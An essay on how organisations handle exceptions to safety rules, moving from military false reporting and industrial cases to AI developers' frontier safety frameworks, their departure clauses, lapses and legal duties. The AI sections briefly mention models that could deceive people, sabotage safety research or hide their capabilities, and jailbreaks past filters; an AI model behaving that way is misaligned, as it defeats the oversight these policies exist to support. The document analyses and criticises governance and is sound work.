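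The organisation can also limit how many exceptions may weaken protection against the same hazard at once. The resin plant might allow only one for overheating. A unit that wanted a second would have to close the first, or ask the plant director to exceed the limit and record the reason. The right number is a matter of judgement, and a strict limit will sometimes block a sound request, but it makes the approver look at the whole list of exceptions before adding another.

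Renewing a waiver should require new evidence that the work is safe, and a month without an accident is very little evidence. The applicant should explain why the original end date slipped and what has changed since. Someone more senior should decide on a second renewal. After that, the organisation should not extend the waiver again. It should restore compliance, stop the work, or apply for a permanent exemption with a full safety argument.

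According to its register, the resin plant has already renewed the exception for Reactor 1's overdue alarm test three times, each time because the technician was busy. The reviewer should check the alarm in person and not just read the form. If the technician still has no time, the plant can hire a contractor to do the test, and the reactor should stay off until the alarm passes.

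## Correcting rules that people cannot follow

If a rule is impossible to follow and asking for an exception is slow or embarrassing, many people will quietly break the rule and report that they complied. Nothing appears in the register of exceptions, and their managers have very little control over the work even though their records are perfect.

### More training than days

In 2002 Leonard Wong of the US Army War College added up the days of training that headquarters required of the Army's company commanders, who typically lead 100 to 200 soldiers. The total was 297 days, but the commanders had only 256 available. Ten years later, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing to deploy could finish all their required training and paperwork.

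Commanders could seldom admit to missing a requirement, so Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, set out to learn what they reported instead. They held discussions with "scores of officers" at five sites, from captains to former brigade commanders and Pentagon staff. Many began by denying that they had ever made a false report. After about 20 minutes they would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then examples came more freely:

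- One soldier in a nine-man squad took an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate.
- A captain reported for months that 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles were ready, while expecting them all to break down if anyone ordered them to move.
- Officers signed forms recording quarterly counselling sessions that had rarely taken place, and took care that the invented dates did not fall on a weekend.
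- In Iraq and Afghanistan, some units did not report contact with the enemy because each report required a slide that they thought nobody used.

The false certificates may have done little harm, but the missing combat reports left headquarters knowing less about the enemy. Once officers accept false reporting on trivial matters, each has to decide what is trivial, and they disagree. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental gunshot that hurt nobody, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline. Pentagon staff said they did not trust the compliance figures they received, so accurate reports lost much of their value too.

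Wong and Gerras conclude that officers lie routinely, but they do not say how they chose the officers they questioned, how many there were or how many admitted to a false report. Nobody can therefore calculate a rate of false reporting from their work. They also pressed people who gave evasive answers, which may have drawn out the truth or the kind of story they were looking for. The officers' accounts are still good evidence that false reporting existed at several levels of the Army, because officers had little reason to invent stories that discredited themselves. A 1970 Army study had also described inaccurate reporting as "rampant". The 297-day figure is less certain, since one exercise can sometimes satisfy two requirements.

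*Lying to Ourselves*, a study of dishonesty in the US Army, mainly recommends that a central authority add up everything the Army requires before it adds more. It also recommends that senior leaders accept honest reports of 85 per cent compliance in some areas, and check minor requirements by sampling rather than by asking for an officer's signature. Sampling can be quick. If a fifth of a unit's certificates are false, and questioning a soldier always reveals whether his or her certificate is false, an auditor who questions 20 soldiers at random has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false certificate.

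In a 1991 survey by Elling, cited by Hale and Borys, 95 per cent of railway workers thought they could never finish their work on time if they kept to the rules. Some 79 per cent said there were too many rules, 77 per cent that rules sometimes contradicted one another, and 70 per cent that they were too complicated. Only 3 per cent used the rule book often, and almost half never used it. These are opinions, and workers who want more freedom have a reason to call their rules unworkable. But a manager can check the complaint about contradictions by comparing the rules, and the rule book cannot be much of a guide to the work if almost half the workers never use it.

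### Fewer rules and less training

The American services have since tried to reduce the number of rules. In 2017 the U.S. Air Force began a review of all its instructions, on the grounds that "when we specify the trivial, we lose focus on the important". About 40 per cent of them were out of date. The first year's cuts removed 226 publications containing 4,795 rules (Air Force Times, *Air Force cuts 226 AFIs in latest salvo against hated queep*, 2018). That was 15 per cent of the publications but probably only about 4 per cent of the rules, because the Air Force had counted more than 130,000 wing-level rules in the directives it planned to review next. By February 2021 it had withdrawn 506 publications (U.S. Air Force, *Reduction initiative axes 506 publications, aims to empower leaders*). Outdated instructions are a sensible place to start, but airmen may already have stopped following them.

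The U.S. Army mainly cut training and paperwork. Its *Army secretary releases reduction requirement memos to improve readiness* lists a travel-risk form among the requirements dropped under a 2018 directive. An officer had told Wong and Gerras that soldiers going on leave just clicked the answers they knew the form required. Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025) reports that the Army ended nearly 350 hours of online coursework for promotion in May 2024, and that many soldiers had been doing online courses in the evenings and at weekends. The Army then announced that it was cutting mandatory training tasks from 24 to 17, making six optional and abolishing one (*Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness*, 2025). Courses now left to commanders include the law of war, occupational safety and combat lifesaving,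 according to Task & Purpose's *Here is the training that the Army says is no longer mandatory*.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered further cuts in the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), which told the services to require cybersecurity training less often. DefenseScoop's *Commanders now responsible for cybersecurity training after Army cuts online course requirement* (2026) reports that since February 2026 soldiers have had to take the Army's standard online course every five years instead of every year, and that commanders decide what else their units need. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the Army had found no difference in results between the annual course and less burdensome methods. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, replied that busy infantry or armoured units would spend any spare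 training time on their main job. Commanders also change posts more often than every five years, so a unit may get a new commander who doesn't take cybersecurity seriously before its soldiers next have to take the course.

Making a course optional removes the reason to fake a certificate, but it can also leave no control. Under loose-tight control, the Army would let commanders choose the training but would measure a result, such as how many soldiers open a simulated malicious email. DefenseScoop found it unclear how the Army would track results.

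Headquarters also keep adding requirements. Stassis (2026), in *Airmen, guardians must complete gas mask seal tests before end of year*, reports that by the end of 2026 every member of the Air Force and Space Force must complete an online course on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, and then an in-person check that their gas mask seals. Both then become annual. One purpose is to support new restrictions on facial hair. A leaking mask can kill its wearer, so the check may well deserve the time, but someone has to find it. Wong and Gerras suggest that a senior leader who is asked for a new training topic should be willing to reply that it must wait until another is dropped.

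The services have described these cuts in pages, hours and numbers of tasks. These figures do not show whether commanders can now complete all the remaining tasks, or whether they report their compliance honestly.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

Some necessary rules fit the work badly, and cutting rules does not solve this problem. People usually adapt such a rule themselves, and the adaptation may work well until someone elsewhere relies on the written version.

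On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. American and allied aircraft were enforcing a no-fly zone there, and a radar aircraft controlled the traffic. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Several practices had moved away from the written plan:

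- Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered it. The Army's helicopters, which flew low and on irregular schedules, often went in first.
- Aircraft were supposed to change radio frequency on entering the zone. Helicopter crews stayed on the frequency they used outside, so they and the fighter pilots could not hear each other.
- Aircraft were supposed to use a different electronic identification code inside the zone. The helicopter crews did not know this and kept the outside code.
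- Controllers on the radar aircraft were supposed to keep track of everyone in the zone, but had come to pay helicopters little attention. None of them warned the fighter pilots.

Most of these habits made sense to the people who had them, and they had caused no such accident in about three years of flying. That morning, the fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead. Their equipment did not receive the right identification code from the Black Hawks, and when the pilots flew past to look, they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

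Snook called this process "practical drift". ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* explains that planners write strict rules because they assume every unit depends closely on the others. In daily work the units seldom do, so the rules seem excessive and people adopt whatever practices get the job done. Then a rare event makes the units depend on one another, and each acts as if the others were still following the original rules. Managers often respond to the resulting accident by making the rules stricter, which Snook thought would lead to more drift. In Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, engineers formally reviewed and approved each step, whereas the units Snook studied in Iraq changed their habits separately and nobody compared them.

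Snook worked backwards from one accident, so his study cannot show how often local practices drift apart harmlessly. Drift also does not fully explain why two trained pilots misidentified the helicopters. The study does suggest asking, about any local adaptation, who else believes that people are following the written rule.

### Changing a procedure during the job

Workers have less reason to secretly adapt a bad procedure if they can get it changed the same day. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, compared how two plants handled changes to procedures in 1992 and 1993. She observed scheduled shutdowns, when crews refuel the reactor and carry out hundreds of repairs and tests to a tight timetable. Both plants required workers to follow written procedures exactly, although everyone knew some steps would turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

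The first plant had as many engineers authorised to change procedures as foremen, and during a shutdown the engineers worked in the foremen's offices. A worker who could not follow a step told the foreman, who called on the engineer, and both signed the change. This usually took very little time.

At the second plant, the foreman wrote the change with the crew. If it affected equipment important for safety, a committee of the plant's top managers had to approve it first. The committee met every morning and could meet at other times if a crew could not wait. Bourrier noticed that the managers cared less about technical details than about how the crew had established that the change was necessary. Foremen could rewrite a rule but could not ignore it, an unusual form of loose-tight control.

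Workers at both plants complied openly. The plants differed mainly in who could change a procedure, and both took care to make changes quickly. At a French plant that Bourrier had studied earlier, managers tacitly left gaps in the procedures, and workers filled them to show their competence and keep some independence. Workers there also worked around the system when they expected slow approval to disrupt their schedule.

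This fits the idea that people are less likely to work around rules silently when the rules are corrected quickly, but the comparison covers only three plants, and Bourrier did not publish waiting times. The French plant differed in other ways, such as how little its groups had in common. It also had an impressive safety record, so silently filling gaps in the rules had not visibly made it less safe.

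However, an unreported repair helps only the crew that makes it. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) spent three months with staff at a water company. Crews there often handed jobs over to other crews, but rarely did so because they could not follow a procedure, since the next crew would probably face the same difficulty. Useful improvements can also stay hidden. The Dutch air force squadron studied by Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues needed at least two weeks of paperwork to reserve land for training. It worked out how to fit all the necessary information on one page without breaking any rule, but the researchers found no sign that the squadron's routines had spread to the rest of the air force as good practice.

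### Change requests and five-year reviews

A rule that many organisations share has to change more slowly than a procedure at one plant. Anyone whom Britain's Military Aviation Authority regulates can send it a form asking it to correct or improve a regulation. It aims to answer within 30 working days, as it does for waivers, and there are four possible answers:

- It accepts the request.
- It partially accepts the request, because it agrees that there is a problem but prefers a different solution.
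- It does not accept the request, for example because the change would cause trouble elsewhere.
- It notes the request for wider study, and tells the applicant roughly when it will return to it.

After accepting a change, the authority assesses its likely impact before drafting anything, then normally consults the people affected for four weeks to three months. Except for safety-critical updates, it publishes flying regulations only in March and September, so a change it accepts in April will take effect in September at the earliest. An operator who cannot comply in the meantime needs a waiver.

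That would be far too slow for a crew in the middle of a repair, but the Black Hawk accident shows why changing a shared rule requires consultation. If one squadron could change a radio frequency in a morning, the others might not hear of it in time. An organisation therefore needs a fast way to change procedures that affect only one team and a slower one for rules that other teams rely on.

The authority also lists waivers and exemptions among the reasons for amending a regulation, so repeated requests for them can lead it to correct the rule. It reviews every regulation within five years of publication, even if nobody has complained. This gives it a chance to find rules that people have quietly stopped following, though a review does not automatically lead to a change. When the authority amends a regulation, anyone with an exception to it should check whether they still need the exception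 and whether its conditions still make sense.

Frequent corrections are a burden in themselves. The Military Aviation Authority (2026) acknowledged that the volume of changes, and especially how fast it was proposing them, was worrying some of the people it regulates. It is now trying out stricter internal checks on which amendments go ahead.

### Changing, enforcing or removing a rule

Hale and Borys propose managing rules in a continuous cycle that begins with the rules an organisation already has. The people who follow them talk regularly with their supervisors about how well they work, and the supervisors take what they learn to technical, safety and legal experts. The organisation then enforces the good rules and rewrites or scraps the bad ones. It tries out new versions with the people who will use them, trains everyone, and goes back to monitoring how well the rules work. Hale and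 Borys offered this as a framework to test in the field, so it is not yet a proven method.

The invented resin plant could turn it into a procedure with five steps:

1. Collect the departures. Every three months, list the rules with repeated exceptions and ask crews which other rules they work around. Promise not to punish anyone for what they reveal, unless they were reckless.
2. Try to follow the rule on an ordinary shift, with the usual staff and tools.
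3. Find out which hazard the rule controls, whether that hazard still exists and who else relies on people following the rule.
4. Choose a response from the table below.
5. Test any new version on one shift, tell everyone who relied on the old one, close the exceptions it replaces and check again after three months.

| What the plant finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The rule does not fit the work, and another method controls the hazard at least as well | Change the rule |
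| The hazard is serious, and people could follow the rule if they had more time, staff or equipment | Keep the rule, and supply what is missing or reduce the work |
| People know the rule and can follow it, and most of them do | Enforce it |
| The hazard has gone, or another rule already controls it | Remove the rule |

Three exceptions to one rule within a year might be enough to start a review, but reviewers cannot decide the result from the number alone. Twelve requests suggest a problem with the rule or with everybody's workload if each comes from a different crew, but a problem with one crew or its equipment if they all come from that crew.

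The hardest choice is often whether to change a rule or give people the means to follow it. The US Navy, for example, could have relaxed the requirement when certifications expired in Japan, but the crews would have been no better trained. Managers will be tempted to relax a rule because that is usually cheaper than hiring people or turning down work. The rule owner should therefore decide, for the same reason that a unit should not approve its own waivers.

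How to enforce a rule also depends on why people broke it. *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, Gill's review of 254 publications, classifies explanations by whether people break rules for their own benefit or to help others, and whether they do so by choice or because those around them taught them to. Managers often assume the motive is selfish and punish it, although Gill concludes that discipline is often ineffective. An operator who skips a check to go home early may deserve a warning, but if a supervisor trained the whole shift to skip it, the plant should deal with the supervisor first.

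Suppose that after a storage tank overflowed, managers at a plant told operators to walk to the tanks every hour and read the levels by eye. The log contains all 24 readings for each day, but the card reader on the gate recorded only nine visits yesterday. A supervisor tries the walk, and it takes 25 minutes. The operator's other tasks take 45 minutes of every hour, so the job requires 70 minutes of work an hour.

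If the managers enforced the rule, operators would have to neglect something else, perhaps the reactors, but without the rule a tank could overflow again. The managers decide to install level sensors that display in the control room and sound an alarm, and to keep one walk per eight-hour shift to look for leaks, which the sensors might miss. The operator's average workload falls to about 48 minutes an hour. Nobody gets into trouble for admitting past false entries, but anyone who logs a walk they have not made under the new rule will face discipline, because they now have time to make it.

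The sensors will take a month to arrive, so the plant needs a temporary arrangement, such as a second person to do the readings. The managers also learn that the tanker crew has been using the logged levels to calculate how much more each tank can hold. They must tell the crew today, before the next delivery, that more than half of yesterday's readings were invented.

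## How AI developers' safety frameworks handle departures

The managers at the resin plant could make sure that nobody who could change a rule would gain from breaking it. Each leading AI developer, however, writes its own safety rules, judges whether it has met them, and earns the revenue when a new model goes on sale.

An AI developer's safety rules are in its frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in an AI model to the safeguards the company should have. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company might need filters that block such requests. It might also need tight security around the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy without the filters. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each have a framework. None of the three companies uses the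 term "loose-tight control", and none appears to have a form for requesting an exception in advance, as British military aviation does.

### The three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025 and appears to still be in force, since OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

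| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | A risk report every three to six months, and protections at least as strong as today's against known chemical and biological weapons | Sufficient safeguards before release if a model has "High" capability, and during development too if it is "Critical" | Tests for "critical capability levels", and a review of the safety case before general release of a model that reaches one |
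| What is left to judgement | Whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its benefits justify the risk | Whether a model has reached a level, and which safeguards are sufficient | Whether a model has reached a level, and whether the safety case is adequate |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |
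| Who can overrule | The board and a trust, whose approval is needed if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | The board | Nobody named in version 3.0 |
| How a departure is recorded | Usually in the next risk report | The company tracks and investigates suspected breaches | No procedure in version 3.0 |
| Who outside is told | The public, with redactions, and sometimes outside reviewers | The public, if OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival | Governments, in some cases of serious risk |

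Google DeepMind added a governance section to version 3.1 of its framework, but the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. The company's promise to governments is also weak. Google DeepMind (2025) "aims" to share information with them about a model that poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, if doing so would help safe AI development, and the company would decide for itself whether those conditions applied.

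Anthropic's governance rules are the most detailed of the three, but they give one employee several roles that other industries separate. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets unclear wording, approves releases and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. These two people therefore perform most of the duties of both the rule owner and the risk owner.

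The two executives face some checks. The board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. Staff can report a suspected breach to someone other than the officer. But for an ordinary release, the board and the trust learn of the decision only after the two executives have made it.

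### Promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was much stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Promises of this kind became known as if-then commitments.

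That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. However, it replaced many detailed requirements with rules about outcomes, because specific methods had quickly gone out of date. It also included two ways to depart from the required safeguards.

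One provision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered delays. If Anthropic found that a model needed stronger safeguards than it could put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. This was close to an alternative means of compliance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. The policy still included this provision in version 2.2, the last before the 2026 rewrite.

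The other, in a footnote, allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival had crossed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Within 13 months, the trigger had widened from a rogue state to any such rival, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before acting.

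A developer can also loosen a rule by rewriting it before it takes effect, as Anthropic did in version 2.2. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated the standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

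Anthropic explained that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get by a "jailbreak", a way of tricking the model past its filters, than by theft. That may well be right, but when a company changes a limit days before it applies, outsiders cannot tell whether the company could have met it. If Anthropic had kept the old standard and published a temporary exception for insiders, with a named risk owner, it would have had the same freedom, and readers could have seen how far its security fell short of the original rule.

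### Four lapses in the first year

When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic also reported how well it had followed version 1.0. Anthropic (2026) still lists the four shortfalls on its policy page:

- It finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of how well models work on their own, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
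- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to show the required margin of safety, which was meant to allow for a sixfold scale-up of the model.

Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. It then doubled the testing interval to six months, clarified the wording on test tasks and dropped the sixfold margin, which its methods could not measure with confidence. It also began tracking the gaps in the incomplete tests.

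Anthropic corrected the rule in three of the four cases. That was reasonable for the margin, because nobody can comply with a limit they cannot measure. The incomplete tests are the most worrying, because a model will seem safer than it is if the testers don't draw out what it can do.

The late tests are the sort of case a waiver is for. The team had a good reason for the delay, because it was improving the tests, and it needed only three days. Under the first policy it had nobody to ask for a waiver, so Anthropic recorded the delay as a failure and doubled the time allowed for everyone, a much bigger change than a three-day waiver would have been.

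### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for being able to automate entry-level AI research. But it admitted that ruling this capability out was getting harder and needed more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it replaced its whole safety policy.

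Version 3.0 and its successors separate the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited slow government action and safeguards that a company might be unable to build alone.

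In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Strong evidence about every competitor will be hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors, all with excellent safeguards, and an independent 70 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each one. It would have strong evidence about all four only 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of the time. The rest of the time, neither promise would require a delay, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

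The 2024 footnote has in effect become the main rule. Previously, Anthropic would have had to justify going ahead with weaker safeguards because of a rival. Now it can usually go ahead unless it has good evidence about its rivals. But it must publish its reasoning and, if the argument about rivals plays a major role, get explicit approval from the board and the trust.

The commentator Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The complaint about broken promises is hard to answer, because an if-then commitment is useful mainly as a guide to what a company will do when complying becomes expensive. In Anthropic's defence, earlier versions said in a footnote that the policy would change. Its argument about careless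 rivals may also be correct, but a company that profits from continuing development is poorly placed to judge it.

### Departures reported after the event

Version 3.4 has a general provision for departures from the safeguards Anthropic describes in its risk reports. Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track any noteworthy deviation and report it, usually in the next risk report. For lasting changes, but not temporary ones, it should also try hard to ensure that the change does not significantly increase the risk.

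A deviation needs no prior approval and no end date. Reports can be six months apart, and each need only cover events up to 30 days before publication, so a deviation that began just after one report's cut-off might not become public for seven months.

The provision has already revealed one serious problem. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic did not notice the gap at the time, and after finding it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. No approval process could have caught the gap, because nobody knew there was a departure to approve. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it, but regular tests of the filter would have been more useful than a promise to report.

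Anthropic is better at recording changes to its plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text and target date of each goal the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The company reported reaching it on 6 October 2026. If a later goal slips, readers can compare it with its original version rather than the latest one.

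### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's most important threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, because all the other dangers could then arrive faster. The company considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers it crossed if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure of scale and efficiency, they would instead become 81 times better.

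Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to define.

The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the public report with a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations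 still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Because the figure is so close to two, whether they had crossed it depends on small choices about how to measure the acceleration.

Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the previous risk report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

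On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold by itself, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

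The decision counts against one prediction by critics. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expected that if a leading developer's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did change the wording in July, but in November it declared the threshold met without waiting for proof. The declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it would have under the first policy. Version 3.4 does not require a pause at this point. It calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, deeper tests of how the models behave, and published progress reports with outside review.

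Anthropic has since gone further than its written policy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Until then, the 14-day wait is a decision by the current management rather than a rule, and Anthropic could shorten it without amending its policy.

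### OpenAI's rival-release clause

OpenAI also allows itself to respond to careless competitors, but it starts from the opposite position. Its normal safeguards apply unless it can show that a rival has changed the situation. The clause can be tested like any other exception rule:

| Test | What the clause provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards | Whether anyone who might misuse OpenAI's model could actually use the rival's |
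| Evidence | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this, and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | What counts as rigorous or meaningful, and who checks |
| Approver | None named, so the general rules apply and the chief executive decides | Any approval by someone independent of the company |
| Limit | OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it | An end date, or a duty to restore the safeguards if the rival improves |

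The public announcement is the best part of the clause, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used it. The limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards is less reassuring. If OpenAI only has to be safer than the rival, its safeguards could fall almost to the level of the least careful company's.

The test for added risk also depends on the baseline OpenAI chooses. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack. Of these, 900 use a rival's model, which helps 80 per cent of them, or 720 people. The other 100 use only OpenAI's model. If OpenAI relaxes its filters so that they stop 60 per cent of the 100 instead of 95 per cent, the number it helps rises from 5 to 40. The total for both models rises from 725 to 760, an increase of about 5 per cent, which could seem too small to matter. Compared with OpenAI's own earlier record, the harm has risen eightfold. A third developer could then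 use 760 as its baseline and argue that a further 5 per cent increase was also small.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework is not much of a commitment, because it does not set a level of assurance that safeguards must reach. This also weakens the clause on rivals, because nobody can measure how far OpenAI has departed from its normal standard without knowing what that standard requires.

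Google DeepMind has been vaguer still. It warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it gave no test for deciding whether they had.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The clearest dispute so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, states that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI had not treated any previous model as High in cybersecurity.

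The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating should have triggered another set of safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that these are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release and had therefore broken California's new AI safety law.

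OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not work that way. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report.

The two sides mostly agree on what OpenAI did but disagree about what the rule meant. OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff had always intended, but the company published it alongside the release it was meant to justify. OpenAI also owned the rule and had a commercial interest in the narrower reading. It could have corrected the wording before the launch, or declared an exception and explained why the model was safe without the extra measures. Critics could then have argued about the risk instead of the rule's wording.

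OpenAI handled a later and potentially more serious case more openly. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing full details of its safety tests. The company replied that it was meeting its public commitments, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

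### What the law requires

GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended to bring it closer to California's law. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply with its AI Act.

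| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The Act's duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Following the framework | Compulsory for large developers | Compulsory for large developers | Required of companies that sign the code |
| Changing it | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Much the same as California | Record what changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
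| Reporting departures | No general duty, but critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No general duty, but safety incidents within 72 hours | Assess adherence at least once a year, including the reasons for any breach, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | For breaching the Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

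No regulator appears to have penalised a company under any of these laws so far for breaking its framework. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission has had the power to fine AI developers for only four months.

California's penalty is small for the companies it covers. The duty to follow a framework applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. Even the smallest of them takes in more than the maximum fine for one violation every day. The fine alone will not deter a release that is worth more than the fine to the company. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and a public finding that a company misled people could cost it far more than the fine.

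The European code comes closest to an exceptions process. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, must look for cases where they did not follow their frameworks and record why. A company that does not follow the code can still comply with the AI Act if it shows the Commission that its alternative is adequate. This is much like the British rule for alternative means of compliance, except that a company may use its method before the European review.

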